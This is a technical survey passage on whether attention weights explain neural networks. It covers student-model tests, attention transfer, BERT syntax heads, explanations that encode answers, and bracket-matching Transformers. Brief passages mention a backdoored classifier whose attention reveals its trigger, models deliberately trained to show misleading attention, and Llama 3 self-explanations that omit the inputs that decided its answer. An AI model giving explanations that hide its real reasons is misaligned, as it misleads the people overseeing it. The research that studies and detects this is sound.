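Removal tests, which are closer to tests of faithfulness, ranked the methods somewhat differently. LIME came first on sufficiency and comprehensiveness but was one of the least helpful methods for most students. The average rank correlation between the student scores and these measures was 0.39. Pruthi and colleagues note that LIME has an advantage in removal tests because it learns from similarly altered texts. Even so, the words that best teach a student to imitate a model need not be the ones whose removal most affects that model.

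People did not clearly benefit from the highlighting. Pruthi and colleagues divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups, showed each worker 40 reviews with the teacher's predictions and highlighted words, and asked them to guess its predictions for 20 more. The teacher had misclassified half of the reviews, so workers could not succeed just by judging sentiment. They guessed correctly 69% of the time when the highlighted words were chosen by attention, 68% when they were chosen by LIME and 75% when they were chosen at random, and none of these differences was statistically significant. With ten workers per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but it provides no evidence that a person reading a heatmap gets the information available to a student model.

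### Copying the patterns without the features

In a vision Transformer, attention moves information between image patches, while every other operation works on each patch separately. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) used this division in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* to study what networks gain from pre-training, the general training they receive before learning a specific task. Pre-training might teach a network which features to compute at each patch or which patches to combine.

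The teacher was a large vision Transformer pre-trained to fill in missing parts of images. The student had the same architecture but random starting weights, and was trained to classify images from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 categories. In the first method, attention copy, the teacher processes every image alongside the student, and the student uses the teacher's attention patterns in place of its own. In the second, attention distillation, the student computes its own patterns and is penalized during training when they differ from the teacher's, so it can work without the teacher afterward.

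| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| From scratch, no teacher | 83.0 |
| Attention copy | 85.1 |
| Attention distillation | 85.7 |
| Fine-tuning all the pre-trained weights | 85.7 |
| Attention copy, untrained teacher | 72.7 |
| Attention distillation, untrained teacher | 76.3 |

Copying recovered 2.1 of the 2.7 points gained from pre-training (78%), and distillation recovered all of them. Using an untrained teacher's attention patterns made the student much worse, so the benefit came from what the teacher had learned, not merely from fixing the student's attention in advance.

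Li and colleagues tested whether the student had recovered the teacher's features from its attention patterns, which the teacher computes from those features and which contain about 10 million numbers per picture. The student's internal vectors were about as dissimilar to the fine-tuned teacher's as those of a network trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned teacher also raised accuracy to 86.3%, which suggests that they made different mistakes. These results make simple copying unlikely, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity measure can miss information stored in a different form.

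The teacher's attention patterns carry information about how to classify pictures, which a student model can use if it can learn everything else by itself. Li and colleagues call the patterns "causally responsible for most of the differences in fine-tuning performance". This is a reasonable causal claim about training a student, because they changed the patterns and measured the student's accuracy. The experiment does not show that the teacher's own output depends on a particular pattern, let alone that a bright patch in one heatmap explains one prediction. Copying only the queries worked slightly better than copying the patterns, at 85.6%, and copying only the keys or only the values also beat training from scratch.

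Attention copy helped less when the teacher was pre-trained on different kinds of pictures from those used in the student's task. With a teacher pre-trained on COCO photographs, attention copy scored 83.1% on ImageNet, almost no better than training from scratch, while fine-tuning the same teacher gave 85.2%. On iNaturalist 2017, a dataset of plant and animal photographs, a student trained from scratch scored 49.7%, attention copy 69.1% and fine-tuning 75.9%. Attention copy kept much of the benefit of pre-training on this dataset, but the teacher's features also helped.

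### Patterns that only some students can use

Attention transfer also depends on the student's architecture. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 model families with the same standard student. Both transfer methods helped the student with seven families and hurt it with the other four: DINOv2, a variant of DINOv2 with extra tokens, CLIP and BEiTv2. In the worst case, the student scored 5.1 points below one trained from scratch. Most of the experiments lasted only 20 epochs (passes through the data), but a smaller set of 100-epoch runs showed the same division.

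The four failing families have components that the standard student lacks, such as DINOv2's learned factors that rescale what each layer adds. When Qin and colleagues gave the student the missing components, with random starting values, attention copy helped the student in all four families instead of harming it. For a small DINOv2 teacher, attention copy went from 3.2 points below training from scratch to 13.7 points above it. The second figure uses a baseline that also has the added components. That baseline scores 3.0 points lower than the standard one, so the components did not help by themselves.

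Qin and colleagues argue that the student's problem is using the teacher's attention patterns, not matching them. Their measurements suggest that both are problems. In the distillation experiments, the standard student matched the early layers almost perfectly but diverged sharply from the teacher in the last three, so it never fully acquired the patterns. However, distilling only the first nine layers was still harmful, which suggests that a student can match patterns it cannot use. The copying experiments are harder to interpret. The paper describes copying the teacher's frozen projection weights, which would not reproduce the teacher's patterns if the student applied them to its own features, but elsewhere it states that the patterns are identical by construction.

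These results are a practical example of usable information, because the same patterns can help one student and harm another. They also give another reason to keep plausibility separate, since a heatmap that neatly outlines the object may be less useful to another model than one that doesn't. Qin and colleagues measured how well the teachers' attention located the main object in a picture, on a scale where higher is better. DeiT-B scored 51.6 and DINOv2-B scored 69.8, but only DeiT-B's patterns transferred successfully.

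### Heads that track grammar

When people have already labelled the target, attention weights can be tested without a second network. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a ready-made classifier. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction of a grammatically related word, then compared these predictions with human grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* articles.

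The baseline always predicts a word at a fixed distance, such as the next word or the word two positions back. The table shows the best head's accuracy for some relations, along with the best fixed distance.

| Relation | Example | Best head (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | the … film | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | watch … film | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and noun | her … film | 80.5 | 47.7 |
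| Subject and verb | critics … agree | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | film critic | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads are far better than their baselines, but others, such as those for nouns that modify other nouns, have respectable accuracy that is little or no better than the baseline. No single head captures grammar as a whole. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, reached the same conclusion for BERT and RoBERTa, a related model. They found heads that tracked individual relations, but none that analysed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline. Further training on a task about grammar or one about meaning did not substantially change the relations they could extract from the heads.

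Attention heads reveal more in combination than individually. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on BERT's attention weights and ordinary word vectors, using the word vectors to set how much each head counted. It identified the grammatical parent of 77% of words. The same kind of classifier did substantially worse with attention from a version of BERT that had trained word vectors but otherwise random weights. The information therefore came from BERT's training and not just from the word vectors or the power of the classifier.

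A head that finds the verb for most direct objects may be following a simpler rule that usually gives the same answer. For determiners, "attend to the next noun" would probably do well, and comparing the head with a fixed-distance baseline cannot rule that rule out. If so, the weights would still be informative about the text's grammar, but it would be wrong to say that the head computes the grammatical relation.

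The patterns give some information about the algorithm. If a head reliably attends from objects to verbs, its queries and keys must distinguish those words, and this is one step of BERT's computation. Clark and colleagues also found that in the direct-object head, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator token, as if the head were switched off for those words. But the pattern doesn't show whether later layers use the connection between object and verb. Testing that requires intervening on the head.

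*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, warns that visualizations of attention often use cherry-picked examples and are not definitive evidence. Clark and colleagues avoided much of this problem by scoring every head on a whole corpus, although they still picked the best of 144 heads for each relation. Htut and colleagues point out that attention weights may reveal little of the grammatical knowledge that models like BERT are known to learn, so a weak result for attention is not evidence that the knowledge is missing.

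### Learning which heads to trust

Pruthi and colleagues suggested learning a simple transformation of a teacher's attention heads that would produce better explanations for students. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) use a similar method, which learns a coefficient for each head. Their method learns to predict how removing part of a text changes the probability of the model's answer, so it is much closer to a test of causal faithfulness than the grammar experiments are.

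As a control, the plain average of all heads did much worse than the learned combination in Phi-3.5-mini. The learned coefficients stay the same for every new text, so whatever the scores get right about the differences between a text's parts must come from the attention weights. The attention therefore contained the information, but an observer who averaged the heads would miss much of it.

The combined score therefore predicts the effect of one kind of intervention well, but this doesn't show that each head's pattern is a faithful explanation, because a head can have a large coefficient merely by correlating with another head that influences the answer. The scores may also draw on clues visible in the text. If a question asks about field goals and only one sentence mentions them, simple word matching would predict that removing that sentence will change the answer. Comparing the scores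 with a predictor that sees only the text and the answer would measure how much the attention adds.

Error detectors use attention similarly, but to predict whether a model's answer is wrong. Weng and colleagues' backdoored digit classifier is a favourable case because it places high attention on the trigger, which a detector could use to flag suspicious inputs without knowing how the trigger worked.

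Ordinary mistakes may leave no such sign. A detector that treated concentrated attention as evidence of reliability would have missed the mistake about the dog's collar in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*.

A detector that successfully predicts a model's mistakes from its attention weights may be measuring the difficulty of the question. If a model spreads its attention widely over confusing texts and also makes more mistakes on them, the wide attention will predict mistakes without causing them. A fair control is a detector given the text and the model's confidence but not its attention. If adding the attention weights improves this detector's predictions, the weights carry information about errors, and users could reasonably check the flagged answers more carefully. Correcting the attention would be justified only if an intervention showed that this also corrects the answers.

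## Attention weights that encode the answer

Suppose a network classifies film reviews in two steps. A selector reads the whole review and highlights one word, and a predictor then labels the review from that word and its position. If training rewards only correct labels, the selector can determine the label itself, then highlight the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. It would highlight "The" in "The acting is superb and I loved it" and "it" in "The plot is a mess and I hated it". The predictor then only has to check which end of the review is highlighted.

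*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as an extreme example of what attention could learn. An observer who knows the code can predict every label from the heatmap. If half the reviews are positive, the heatmap carries one bit about the output, which is the maximum. But it is misleading as an explanation, because in the first review it highlights "The" and leaves out "superb" and "loved", the words that made the review positive.

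### Information in the choice of highlight

A highlight gives an observer the content of some words and also the fact that the selector chose them. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call an explanation encoding if this choice helps to predict the output beyond what the highlighted content does. Let v be a set of positions and a the content there, and let E_v be 1 if the selector highlights exactly those positions. The explanation is encoding if, for some highlights that occur in practice,

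$$P(y\mid x_v=a,\;E_v=1)\neq P(y\mid x_v=a)$$

Suppose "The" begins as many positive reviews as negative ones. Someone who knows only that a review begins with "The" gives it a 0.5 probability of being positive. Learning that the selector highlighted "The" raises that probability to 1.

Encoding is harder to notice when the highlighted content is relevant. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better predictor. An explanation that highlights only the better predictor omits the troponin result that made it better.

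Puli and colleagues illustrate this with three random bits. If the third bit is 1, the output equals the first bit 90% of the time. If the third bit is 0, it equals the second bit 90% of the time. An explanation highlights whichever of the first two bits matters. When the first bit is 1, the output is 1 with probability 0.7 (the average of 0.9 and 0.5), but this rises to 0.9 if we also know that the explanation highlighted the first bit. The difference comes from the third bit, which determines which bit is highlighted but isn't highlighted itself. Highlighting the third bit as well would remove the difference.

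A third kind of encoding produces convincing heatmaps. In "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a selector might use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then highlight "terrible" because that word is a stronger sign of a negative review, even though it describes the day, not the movie.

### Selectors that learn a code

Jethani and colleagues proved that training a selector and predictor together, with a penalty for each highlighted input, favors such codes. When the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution highlights at most one input per example. For instance, a 784-pixel picture has more than enough positions to represent ten digits.

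L2X, a method whose selector highlights a fixed number of inputs, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. A separate predictor was trained on random selections of pixels, so it could not learn to infer the digit from L2X's choice of pixel. Given the pixels that L2X had chosen, this predictor was right only 11.4% of the time, about as often as guessing, which shows that nearly all the information had been in which pixel L2X chose.

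Similar codes can appear in text. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show an example in which a model's selector highlighted only a full stop in a beer review, and the model correctly labelled the review as positive about the beer's appearance. They acknowledge picking this example, but it illustrates their argument that a selector can create a correlation absent from the data. Full stops may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector chooses them more often in positive reviews, a highlighted full stop becomes a sign of a positive review.

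Their main experiment is less convincing. A predictor trained on a random tenth of each review reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. It had probably memorized the fragments, since random selection cannot encode the label and the predictor did not generalize well to new reviews.

### Combinatorial shortcuts in attention

Bai and colleagues call the equivalent problem in attention a combinatorial shortcut. A model's later layers receive the attention weights multiplied by the content, so the weights can carry information in addition to the content.

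To demonstrate this, they trained classifiers on IMDb film reviews. The query came from the whole review, but attention could fall only on its first five tokens and on four default tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", which were the same for every review. When the next layer simply added up the weighted vectors, the attention weights encoded the label. "A" received 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones, where the other three default tokens together received more than 93%. A model that attends only to meaningful words should mostly ignore all four default tokens.

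The set-up makes such a code hard to avoid, because the first five words of a review rarely reveal its sentiment and the rest of the review could influence the prediction only through the weights. An ordinary classifier can attend directly to "superb" and is not penalized for attending to too many words. The experiment therefore shows that attention can learn a code under these constraints, but not how often it does so in normal use.

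Bai and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to train the later layers with random attention weights, freeze those layers, and only then train the attention layer. The later layers are never trained on the attention layer's own weights, so they cannot learn to decode the answer from them.

The other remedy gives each training example an importance of

$$w=\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid m)}$$

where m is the attention pattern and y is the label. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive, but 90% of those with the highlight on the first word are. Positive reviews with that pattern then count 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times each, and negative ones count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. Both groups now have the same total importance, so the pattern no longer predicts the label. This fails for a perfect code, because there are no negative reviews with that pattern to count more heavily.

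The table shows the percentage of attention on the default tokens for a model that adds up the weighted vectors and for one that processes them in order with a recurrent convolutional network.

| Later layers | Reviews | Ordinary training | Random attention first | Reweighted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Positive | 68.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Sum | Negative | 93.5 | 20.6 | 6.7 |
| Recurrent | Positive | 17.0 | 2.6 | 20.5 |
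| Recurrent | Negative | 85.2 | 15.7 | 20.8 |

For encoding, the difference between positive and negative reviews matters more than the total attention to the default tokens. Reweighting nearly eliminated this difference, although the recurrent model's attention to the default tokens in positive reviews rose slightly. Training with random attention reduced the totals but left them three to six times higher for negative reviews. The default tokens may still have worked as weak sentiment words, since the vector for "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", and the vectors for the other three are closer to "bad".

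Bai and colleagues also used L2X to explain existing models, and measured how often a model gave the same output from the highlighted parts alone. On IMDb, it did so 89.2% of the time. When the selector also received the model's output, the figure fell to 48.8%, and the selector often highlighted words such as "and". Starting the training with random selections raised the figure to 97.1%. The same change lowered the figure for handwritten digits from 94.9% to 66.3%, probably because random pixels rarely contain enough information to learn from. Even the 97.1% doesn't show that the model relied on the highlighted words, because a selector that receives the output can pick words that support it, like "terrible" in the earlier example.

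### Why a code is causally active

Later layers use an attention pattern that encodes the answer, whereas they can't use the pattern of a head whose output is multiplied by zero. They receive only a weighted sum of value vectors, so the weights can affect what they receive only if the values differ between positions. The values usually do differ, because the words differ and many models add information about position.

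Suppose each value vector has two entries. The first records the word's sentiment, and the second is 1 for the first word, −1 for the last and 0 for the others. Full attention on "The" at the start of a review produces (0, 1), and full attention on "it" at the end produces (0, −1). If the final layer multiplies the second entry by 5 to get the logit, the probability of a positive label is 0.993 with attention on "The" and 0.007 with attention on "it".

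Moving the attention from the first word to the last reverses the label. Jain and Wallace's shuffling test would therefore show that the prediction depends heavily on the weights, and the weights would also meet their exclusivity requirement. But replacing "The" with "A" while holding the weights fixed doesn't change the output, because the attention pattern causes the output and the content of the highlighted word has no effect on it.

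The words that matter affect the label only through the attention weights. Replacing "superb" and "loved" with "dreadful" and "hated" moves the selector's highlight to the last word and changes the label. A gradient computed with the weights held fixed, as in Jain and Wallace's experiments, misses this effect. If earlier layers have not mixed information between words, this gradient gives "superb" an importance of zero.

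A code in the attention weights can still help show how the network works. Someone who discovers it learns that the network chooses a label while computing its attention and that the later layers mostly decode that choice. The usual reading of a heatmap would suggest instead that the highlighted words supply the evidence.

Researchers can also deliberately train models to display misleading attention weights, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* notes.

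### Scores that miss encoding

Some common evaluations give encoding explanations perfect scores. ROAR removes the highlighted inputs, trains a new model on the rest, and rates the explanation highly if the new model does badly. In the three-bit example, removing whichever of the first two bits matters leaves nothing that predicts the output, so the explanation gets the best possible score even though it hides the third bit. Evaluations that retrain a model on the highlighted inputs can fail too, as Jethani and colleagues point out, because the new model can learn to infer the output from which inputs are highlighted.

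Their alternative, EVAL-X, uses the predictor trained on random selections. Puli and colleagues score an explanation by the average log probability that this predictor gives to the correct output. They prove that an explanation with the best possible score cannot be encoding, but an encoding explanation can still score higher than a non-encoding one when neither reaches the best score. For example, if an explanation of the three bits may highlight only one, always highlighting the first scores −0.61, while switching between the first two according to the hidden third bit scores higher, at −0.44.

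This probably explains a disagreement about REAL-X, a method from Jethani and colleagues that trains its selector with such a predictor. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) report that REAL-X avoids the problem because it always highlighted the input that determined which others mattered. But Puli and colleagues, who allowed REAL-X to highlight only one input or one part of a picture, found that it left this input out in at least 80% of cases in a simulation and in every case in a test on pictures. Training a predictor on random selections stops it from learning a code, but the selector can still use information it doesn't show.

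Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the information in the choice itself:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;y\mid x_v=a)\big]$$

With λ = 20, the value they used, the score of the switching explanation of the three bits falls to about −2.5, while the non-encoding explanation stays at −0.61. They prove that a large enough λ puts every encoding explanation below every non-encoding one. In practice, researchers have to estimate the penalty, and a large λ magnifies any error in that estimate.

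They applied the STRIPE-X score to explanations from Llama 3, a language model. Each review had the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The model had to judge the film and list all the words it had used to decide. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the second sentence, which the reader needs to tell which adjective applies. The explanations scored −2.78, well below −0.69, the lowest possible score on this task for an explanation that doesn't encode the answer.

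### Controls for tests of informativeness

Attention weights that encode the answer most clearly undermine tests that give an observer the weights during both training and prediction. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's frozen-weight test, the word-by-word classifier could have learned to decode the answer from the recurrent model's attention weights. A control would be to train that classifier with random weights and supply the recurrent model's weights only at test time. If their benefit disappeared, the original result might have come from encoded answers, although the classifier might also have needed training on realistic weights.

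Another control is to give an observer the weights without the words. The observer might predict well even if the weights don't encode the answer, since reviewers may tend to put praise early and complaints late. But if adding the words barely improved the predictions, a high score would be weak evidence that the highlighted words matter.

The test that measures mutual information between the highest-ranked hidden state and the output has the same weakness. In the toy case, that state belongs to the first word in positive reviews and the last word in negative ones. If the state contains any sign of its position, it carries a full bit of information about the output even when the words are meaningless. Estimating the penalty in STRIPE-X would show how much of the measured information came from the choice of state. But the penalty is defined for highlights that are either on or off, so researchers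 would first have to convert the weights, for example by keeping the top tenth. The estimate could then miss an answer encoded in the exact sizes of the weights.

Withholding the weights at test time is a stronger safeguard. Pruthi and colleagues did this with their student models, and a deliberate code for the label did not help those students. The vision students trained by attention distillation had the same protection. The safeguard does not rule out highlights chosen to support an answer already reached, since a student could still learn about sentiment from highlighted words like "terrible".

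Tests that blank out unhighlighted words need a further control, because the blanks can also convey information. Ellinson and colleagues give the example of a café whose profits depend on different drinks in warm and cold weather. A selector can blank out the temperature only on warm days, so that a blank means "warm". When the two cases are equally common, their theory predicts that such a code can hide the important input half the time. In their experiments, L2X highlighted the important input about 58% of the time, and INVASE, another method that trains the selector and predictor together, did so about 51% of the time.

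Ellinson and colleagues' own method replaces part of each input with a random value drawn from the data, and it highlighted the important input in a median of 100% of cases. In text, a random word might look out of place and reveal the replacement. They can guarantee that no information leaks, but only if selection is all-or-nothing and the replacements fit the remaining inputs.

These controls are unnecessary if the aim is only to predict the model's output, since attention weights that encode the answer can do that. They matter when someone uses the result to claim that the highlighted words were the reasons for the output, a claim that also requires an intervention on the words themselves. Researchers can replace a highlighted word while holding the attention weights fixed, as Huang and Chan did in one version of their test, and separately move the weight without changing the words. If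 only the second change affects the output, the model is responding to where the weight falls and not to what the highlighted word means.

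## Reading an algorithm from an attention pattern: the case of matching brackets

Researchers rarely know which algorithm a trained network runs, so they can't check whether its attention patterns reflect it. Matching brackets is an exception. The task has a short textbook algorithm, and its rules are simple enough for researchers to prove what every correct network must have in common. Early work found attention patterns that seemed to display the textbook algorithm. Later work proved that a network can solve the task with equal attention weights, and found that training usually produces patterns that don't resemble the textbook algorithm.

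### Brackets and the stack

A Dyck language consists of all well-matched strings of brackets of given types. Dyck-2, which has two types, includes "( [ ] )" but not "( [ ) ]", because the round bracket closes before the square one inside it.

The usual way to read such a string uses a stack, a list that a program changes only at its top end. The program adds each opening bracket to the top. At each closing bracket, it checks that the top item has the same type and removes it. Whatever is then on top determines which closing bracket may come next:

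| Read so far | Stack (top on the right) | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | ) |
| ( [ | ( [ | ] |
| ( [ ] | ( | ) |
| ( [ ] ) | empty | none |

The depth is the number of brackets on the stack, which equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. With one type of bracket, a network needs only the depth to continue a string correctly. With two or more, it also needs the type of the top bracket, which may be hundreds of tokens back.

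### A pattern that looks like a stack

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained two-layer Transformers with four heads per layer on strings of up to 50 brackets. After each bracket, the network had to predict every bracket that could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if the predictions were right at every position. They trained one version with a special start token before each string and one without.

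With the start token, the second layer's attention looked like a stack. Each closing bracket put nearly all its attention on the last unmatched opening bracket, or on the start token if there was none. In "( [ ]", for example, "]" attended to "(", the top of the stack. Ebrahimi and colleagues called a network's attention compatible with a stack if, at every closing bracket that leaves another bracket open, at least one head's largest weight falls on the last unmatched opening bracket.

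| Network on Dyck-2 | Compatibility at training lengths | Accuracy, 76–100 brackets | Accuracy, 102–126 brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| With start token | perfect | 93.3% | 58.8% |
| Without start token | almost zero | 14.5% | close to 0% |

The network without the start token was nearly perfect on strings of 40 to 50 brackets but failed on longer ones. Its success on the shorter strings shows that a network can answer correctly without stack-like attention. In the networks with the start token, accuracy and compatibility were correlated across lengths at about 0.9 or more. These results seemed to show that the stack-like pattern reflected a general algorithm, while the other network had learned something that works only for short strings.

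*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) seemed to give this conclusion theoretical support with a two-layer network designed by hand. A head in the first layer attends equally to all earlier positions and gives opening brackets a value of 1 and closing brackets −1, so its output is the depth divided by the number of tokens. The second layer uses the depths to attend to the matching bracket. The design proves that a stack-like solution exists, but training may find a different one.

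### Why matched brackets must cancel

Wen and colleagues asked what all successful networks must have in common. They considered two-layer Transformers and strings whose depth never exceeds a fixed limit. They assumed that the first layer gives each bracket a vector e that depends only on its type and depth. In the second layer, normalization rescales the head's output to a fixed length before it joins the residual stream.

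Their proof resembles the pumping lemma, a classic tool for studying formal languages that repeats part of a string as often as necessary. Take a prefix such as "( [ ]", which leaves "(" open. Inserting matched pairs earlier in the prefix doesn't change which closing bracket is legal, whether there is one pair or a thousand. Let v be the head's weighted sum for the original prefix, before the softmax divides by the total, and let c be what each inserted pair adds. With β pairs, the normalized output is

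$$\frac{v+\beta c}{\|v+\beta c\|}$$

If c is not zero, this vector approaches c/‖c‖ as β grows, whatever v is. But only v records whether the open bracket is round or square. Suppose v is (1, 0) for a round bracket and (−1, 0) for a square one, and each pair adds (0, 0.1). The normalized outputs for the two cases are 2 apart with no inserted pairs, 1.41 apart after 10 pairs and 0.02 apart after 1,000. With enough pairs, the later layers can no longer distinguish the two cases. A network that is right at every length must therefore have c = 0, which means the two brackets of a matched pair cancel.

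For two contributions to cancel, the value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the shorter vector must have proportionally more weight. The lengths of the value vectors don't depend on which bracket is attending to them, so the ratio of the weights can't depend on it either. Since the softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, this gives

$$(e_{\text{open}}-e_{\text{close}})^{\top}W_K^{\top}W_Q\,(e_q-e_{q'})=0$$

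Here e_open and e_close are the vectors of an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it, and e_q and e_q′ are the vectors of any two closing brackets that might attend to them. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They prove that it is necessary for perfect prediction at every length, as long as every bracket's value vector makes some contribution after normalization. It is also sufficient in the sense that suitable value vectors and later layers exist if the first layer's vectors differ enough from one another.

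The balance condition doesn't restrict which brackets get the most attention. If one closing bracket gives "[" and its partner "]" weights of 0.4 and 0.2, another can give them 0.02 and 0.01, because the ratio is still two to one.

Cancellation may also help explain why Ebrahimi and colleagues' stack-like network got worse on longer strings. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so even a head that concentrates on one bracket gives a little weight to every matched pair. If the two brackets in each pair don't cancel exactly, the remainders can add up as the string gets longer.

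### Solving the task with equal weights

Setting the query and key matrices to zero makes every score zero and every weight equal, which satisfies the balance condition. Wen and colleagues conclude that a two-layer Transformer with uniform attention in both layers can predict Dyck strings of any length perfectly. It needs a start token and a mask that hides later tokens, but no other information about position.

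The start token lets the first layer compute the depth. After n brackets, the average of the +1 and −1 values is the depth divided by n + 1, and the start token's share of the average is 1 divided by n + 1. Dividing the first by the second gives the depth. Without the start token, "(" and "( (" would have the same average.

The second layer gives each combination of bracket type and depth its own direction. An opening bracket has a vector in that direction, and a closing bracket has the negative of its opening bracket's vector. The table shows the calculation for "( [ ]" and compares it with a stack-like head that uses the same value vectors. The first entry of each vector is for round brackets at depth 1, and the second is for square brackets at depth 2.

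| Token | Value vector | Uniform weight | Weight × value | Stack-like weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0) | 0.25 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| ( | (1, 0) | 0.25 | (0.25, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| [ | (0, 1) | 0.25 | (0, 0.25) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| ] | (0, −1) | 0.25 | (0, −0.25) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (0.25, 0) | | (1, 0) |

The square brackets cancel and only "(" remains. Once rescaled to length 1, both heads' outputs are (1, 0), so the later layers receive the same input from either head, even though one heatmap highlights "(" and the other is an even grey.

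If several brackets are open, the sum contains all of them. The prefix "( [" leaves "(" open at depth 1 and "[" open at depth 2. The residual stream carries the depth of the last token, which is 2, so the later layers can pick out "[" and predict "]". The network therefore keeps something like a stack in the head's output, which a heatmap of the weights can't show.

This is a complete example of the indispensable averaging head from the earlier thought experiment. The heatmap seems faithful, although Wen and colleagues describe this case as a violation of faithfulness. Its even grey correctly shows that the head takes an average, and the output depends on these weights. Moving 0.1 of the attention from "]" to "[" changes the sum to (0.25, 0.2), as if the square bracket were still open. However, the heatmap is uninformative about how the brackets match.

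### The patterns that training produces

Even if a uniform solution exists, training may not produce anything like it, so Wen and colleagues examined what training does produce. They trained two-layer, one-head Transformers on Dyck-2 strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with a maximum depth of 4. All the networks predicted the final closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time. Their second-layer attention patterns were usually not stack-like, and differed between random seeds.

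To measure this difference, Wen and colleagues added up the squared differences between the weights in two attention patterns for the same prefix. They averaged the result over 40 random initializations:

| Networks | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer, with position information | 2.20 |
| Ordinary first layer, without position information | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
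| Randomly generated patterns | 2.85 |

The first two figures are close to the random baseline, but patterns can differ by much more than that. Random weights are usually spread over many positions, which makes two random patterns fairly similar, whereas two rows that each put all their weight on a different position differ by 2. In further experiments with a slightly different architecture and strings of 19 brackets, the average difference was between 5 and 9 in the second layer and about 24 to 26 in the third layer of deeper networks, compared with 3.33 for random patterns. The first layers differed by 0.23 or less, so someone who looked only at them would conclude that training always finds the same solution.

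The restricted first layer made the patterns much more repeatable across seeds, so an observer who knows what information reaches a head can expect its pattern to be fairly stable. But when Wen and colleagues tried three ways of representing type and depth, the resulting patterns looked quite different.

The networks with a restricted first layer are also poor evidence of how often training produces stack-like attention, because the restriction often rules it out. In "( ) ( [ ]", the top of the stack is the second "(". Both round opening brackets have the same type and depth, so they have the same key and any head must give them equal weight. The networks with an ordinary first layer and position information don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that stack-like patterns are not the norm.

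The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ebrahimi and colleagues used larger networks with four heads and counted a network as compatible if any head pointed to the right bracket. A network with a single head has fewer chances to meet that criterion. Wen and colleagues' experiments show that researchers can't assume a stack-like pattern will appear, but they don't show how often it appears in larger networks.

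The variation in attention patterns between seeds counts against using attention to identify the algorithm only if all the networks learned the same algorithm, and nobody worked out which one each network had learned. They might have learned different algorithms, since all were accurate on short strings but many did noticeably worse on long ones. If so, an informative measure should produce different patterns.

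Attention can also look meaningful when it has nothing to do with the task. Wen and colleagues trained Transformers to copy a bracket string token by token, which a network can do through the residual stream without attention. Some heads still had tidy patterns, such as attending only to closing brackets. An observer might mistake these for part of a bracket-matching algorithm, even though copying doesn't require matching brackets. Ablating these heads would show whether the copying depended on them.

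### What balance reveals

The balance condition reflects what the network computes, and someone who knows which brackets match may be able to see it in the attention weights. They can divide the weight on each opening bracket by the weight on its matching closing bracket and check whether the ratio is the same in every row that belongs to a closing bracket. Looking only at where the bright cells are would not reveal the balance condition.

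Violating the condition is more informative than satisfying it. Under Wen and colleagues' assumptions, a network that violates the condition cannot be right at every length. But a head satisfies the condition whenever its scores depend only on the attended token, so even a uniform head in a network that has learned nothing about brackets satisfies it. The value vectors help to show whether a head that satisfies the condition is matching brackets. If matched brackets have value vectors that point in opposite directions, with lengths that exactly offset their attention weights, the head is very probably cancelling them. The evidence for the algorithm then comes from the relation between the weights and the vectors they multiply.

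Wen and colleagues tested the link between balance and generalization on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. Among ordinarily trained networks with a restricted first layer, those that violated balance less were more accurate on these long strings. The researchers then added a penalty to training. They put nested, fully matched brackets in front of a string s and penalized any change in the network's outputs T:

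$$R(s)=\mathbb{E}_{r,\,p_r}\big[\|T(s\mid p_r\oplus s)-T(s)\|^2\big]$$

where p_r contains r nested pairs and ⊕ joins two strings. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

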